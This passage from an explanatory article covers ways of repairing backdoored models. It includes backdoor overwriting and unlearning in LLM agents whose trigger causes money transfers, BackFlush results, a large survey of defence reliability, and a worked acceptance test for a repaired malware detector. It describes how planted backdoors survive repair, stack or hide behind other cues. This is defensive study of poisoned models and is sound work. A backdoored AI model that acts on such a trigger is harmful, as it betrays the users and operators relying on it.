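Planting the new backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to cause the new backdoor's action. A tester who checked only whether the trigger still caused a money transfer could miss that change. The unlearning step removed most of the surviving backdoors. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and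 in 14 of 18 when they trained it to name the known trigger and refuse. The agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points with the simpler training.

Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. Against several, the new backdoor alone erased only 36% of them, although unlearning it afterwards cleared 19 of 21 in the cases tested. Traces of a backdoor may also remain. In one repaired model, the trigger no longer changed the agent's behaviour, but words related to the backdoor were still among those its internal state favoured. The study didn't test whether further training could turn these traces back into a working backdoor.

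*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest attack success rates. The method trains a suspect model on harmless new material, here science questions, and then makes it unlearn that material by turning the model's internal representations of it in the opposite direction. Training on ordinary questions continues throughout to protect the model's other abilities. The table gives results for Mistral 7B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here children's stories, so lower is better.

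| Repair | How it works | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.6% | 98.3% | 5.7 |
| W2SDefense | Trains the model to imitate a clean one | 44.4% | 89.1% | 11.6 |
| BEEAR | Trains against disturbances of the internal state that cause harmful answers | 30.5% | 91.0% | 10.6 |
| Model-Merging | Combines the parameters of several models | 20.2% | 99.0% | 15.1 |
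| Locphylax | Plants known triggers and unlearns them | 13.3% | 98.1% | 10.6 |
| BackFlush | Adds harmless material and unlearns it | 1.0% | 98.6% | 6.4 |

After BackFlush, attacks also succeeded less than 1% of the time in a Llama and a Qwen model, compared with 23% to 60% after the seven older methods. The backdoors included fixed statements, the kind that mostly survived in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, so the method of unlearning probably matters. The evidence comes only from the method's developers, who tested four kinds of trigger, including typing errors and repeated words. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

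### Why a published result may not carry over

A repair that worked in a paper may fail on another model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four network designs. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

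The best defence on one data set could be among the worst on another. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which selects clean examples before training, both stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high, at about 66% to 80%. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the network or didn't finish. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy with Metasift was only about 9% to 13%. NAD, which trains a suspect network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, was one of the better defences on the digits and on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

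When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable. They used every defence with its default settings, as a buyer without special knowledge might, so careful tuning could have improved some results.

The papers Abad and colleagues reviewed rarely prepare a user for this. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' own tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy ranged from 82% with one defence to below 4% with another.

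Average accuracy can also hide damage to small groups, such as the rare malware families mentioned earlier. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the poisoning defences it evaluated increased protection but worsened performance on some parts of the data. It recommends measuring this effect in every evaluation.

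### What a repair costs a clean model

Papers usually measure the harm done by a repair as the accuracy that the backdoored model loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu show that this can be misleading. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, the standard settings keep training steps the same size, although networks normally need smaller steps towards the end, so the resulting networks are undertrained. Fine-tuning completes their training, which raises their accuracy and makes removing the backdoor appear harmless.

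To separate these effects, the researchers applied the same repairs to a matching network without a backdoor. With the settings for WaNet, one of the three attacks, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the clean network's accuracy by 1.84 points on average. After the researchers corrected the step size, the same repairs lowered its accuracy by 0.78 points. The researchers also read 48 papers on defences in full and found two that relied on such undertrained networks to claim that a backdoor can be removed without losing accuracy.

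With BackdoorBench's settings for BadNets, which train the networks properly, seven of eight repairs lowered the clean network's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, destroyed the network. Of the seven, fine-tuning lowered accuracy the least and I-BAU, which trains the network to resist small changes to its inputs, lowered it the most. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-Pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

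These figures help a team decide whether to repair a model that may not have a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

I-BAU lowered the accuracy of backdoored networks by 3.85 points in the same tests. For a model with a 10% chance of a backdoor, the expected drop is 0.9 × 5.70 + 0.1 × 3.85, or about 5.5 points. Fine-tuning would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, but it is more likely to leave a backdoor in place.

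### An acceptance test for a repaired model

Suppose a company has bought a malware detector, recovered a trigger that makes it classify malware as benign, and repaired it. The company has also trained a detector of the same design on data it trusts and applied the same repair to this clean model. The clean model isn't accurate enough on older malware to replace the purchased one, but it shows how the repair affects a model without a backdoor.

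Before testing, the company sets four limits for the repaired model:

- Recall must be at least 90%, and the false positive rate must be at most 1%.
- The recovered trigger may make at most 2% of the detected malware pass.
- No other plausible cue may lower recall by over 2 percentage points more than it does in the clean model.
- No malware family may lose more than a quarter of its detections.

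The test uses 10,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious files, all newer than the training data and none used in the repair.

| | Purchased model before repair | After repair | Clean model before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless files flagged | 60 | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| Malicious files flagged | 1,880 | 1,840 | 1,890 | 1,862 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

The repaired model's recall is 92% and its false positive rate is 0.9%, so it meets the first limit. Its accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The clean model lost about 0.5 points, so the repair itself probably caused nearly all of the loss.

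The purchased model flagged 36 of 40 files from one malware family before the repair, but only 18 after it. The same repair lowered the clean model's count from 37 to 20, so it would probably harm detection of this family in any similar model. The drop in detection breaks the last limit, but the company may be able to fix it by adding examples of the family to the clean data and repeating the repair.

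For the matched pairs, the company takes 1,000 of the malicious files and adds one feature at a time. The repaired model flags 920 of these files before anything is added. The company tests the recovered trigger, and also the same features with different values, because the planted trigger may differ from the recovered one. It also tests text from a popular installer and the name of a well-known software publisher, both of which are common in harmless files.

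| Added feature | Repaired model: "malicious" to "benign" | Repaired model: "benign" to "malicious" | Clean model after repair: "malicious" to "benign" | Clean model after repair: "benign" to "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered trigger | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Same features, other values | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Installer text | 14 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Publisher's name | 212 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

Before the repair, the recovered trigger made 97% of the detected malware pass as benign. It now makes 9 of 920 files (1.0%) pass. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, still within the limit. The clean model reacts similarly to the trigger, so the repair appears to have removed that backdoor.

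The reason to reject the repaired model is that adding the publisher's name lowers its recall by 20.9 percentage points, from 92.0% to 71.1%, while the clean model loses only 0.6 points. The name may be a second planted trigger or an accidental cue in the supplier's data. Either way, an attacker who learns about it can use it to get about one in five otherwise detected files past the detector.

If the clean model had lost as much, the cause would more likely be the repair or a cue found in both sets of training data. The company would still have to reject the repaired model, but it would look for a different repair or better data instead of suspecting the supplier.

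The company could train the model to ignore the publisher's name and run the test again. But it found this cue by trying only two guesses unrelated to the recovered trigger, and passing a second test with the same cues would be little evidence that the model ignores other cues. Unless the company can get and check the supplier's training data, it is safer to discard the model and improve the clean one with more examples of older malware.
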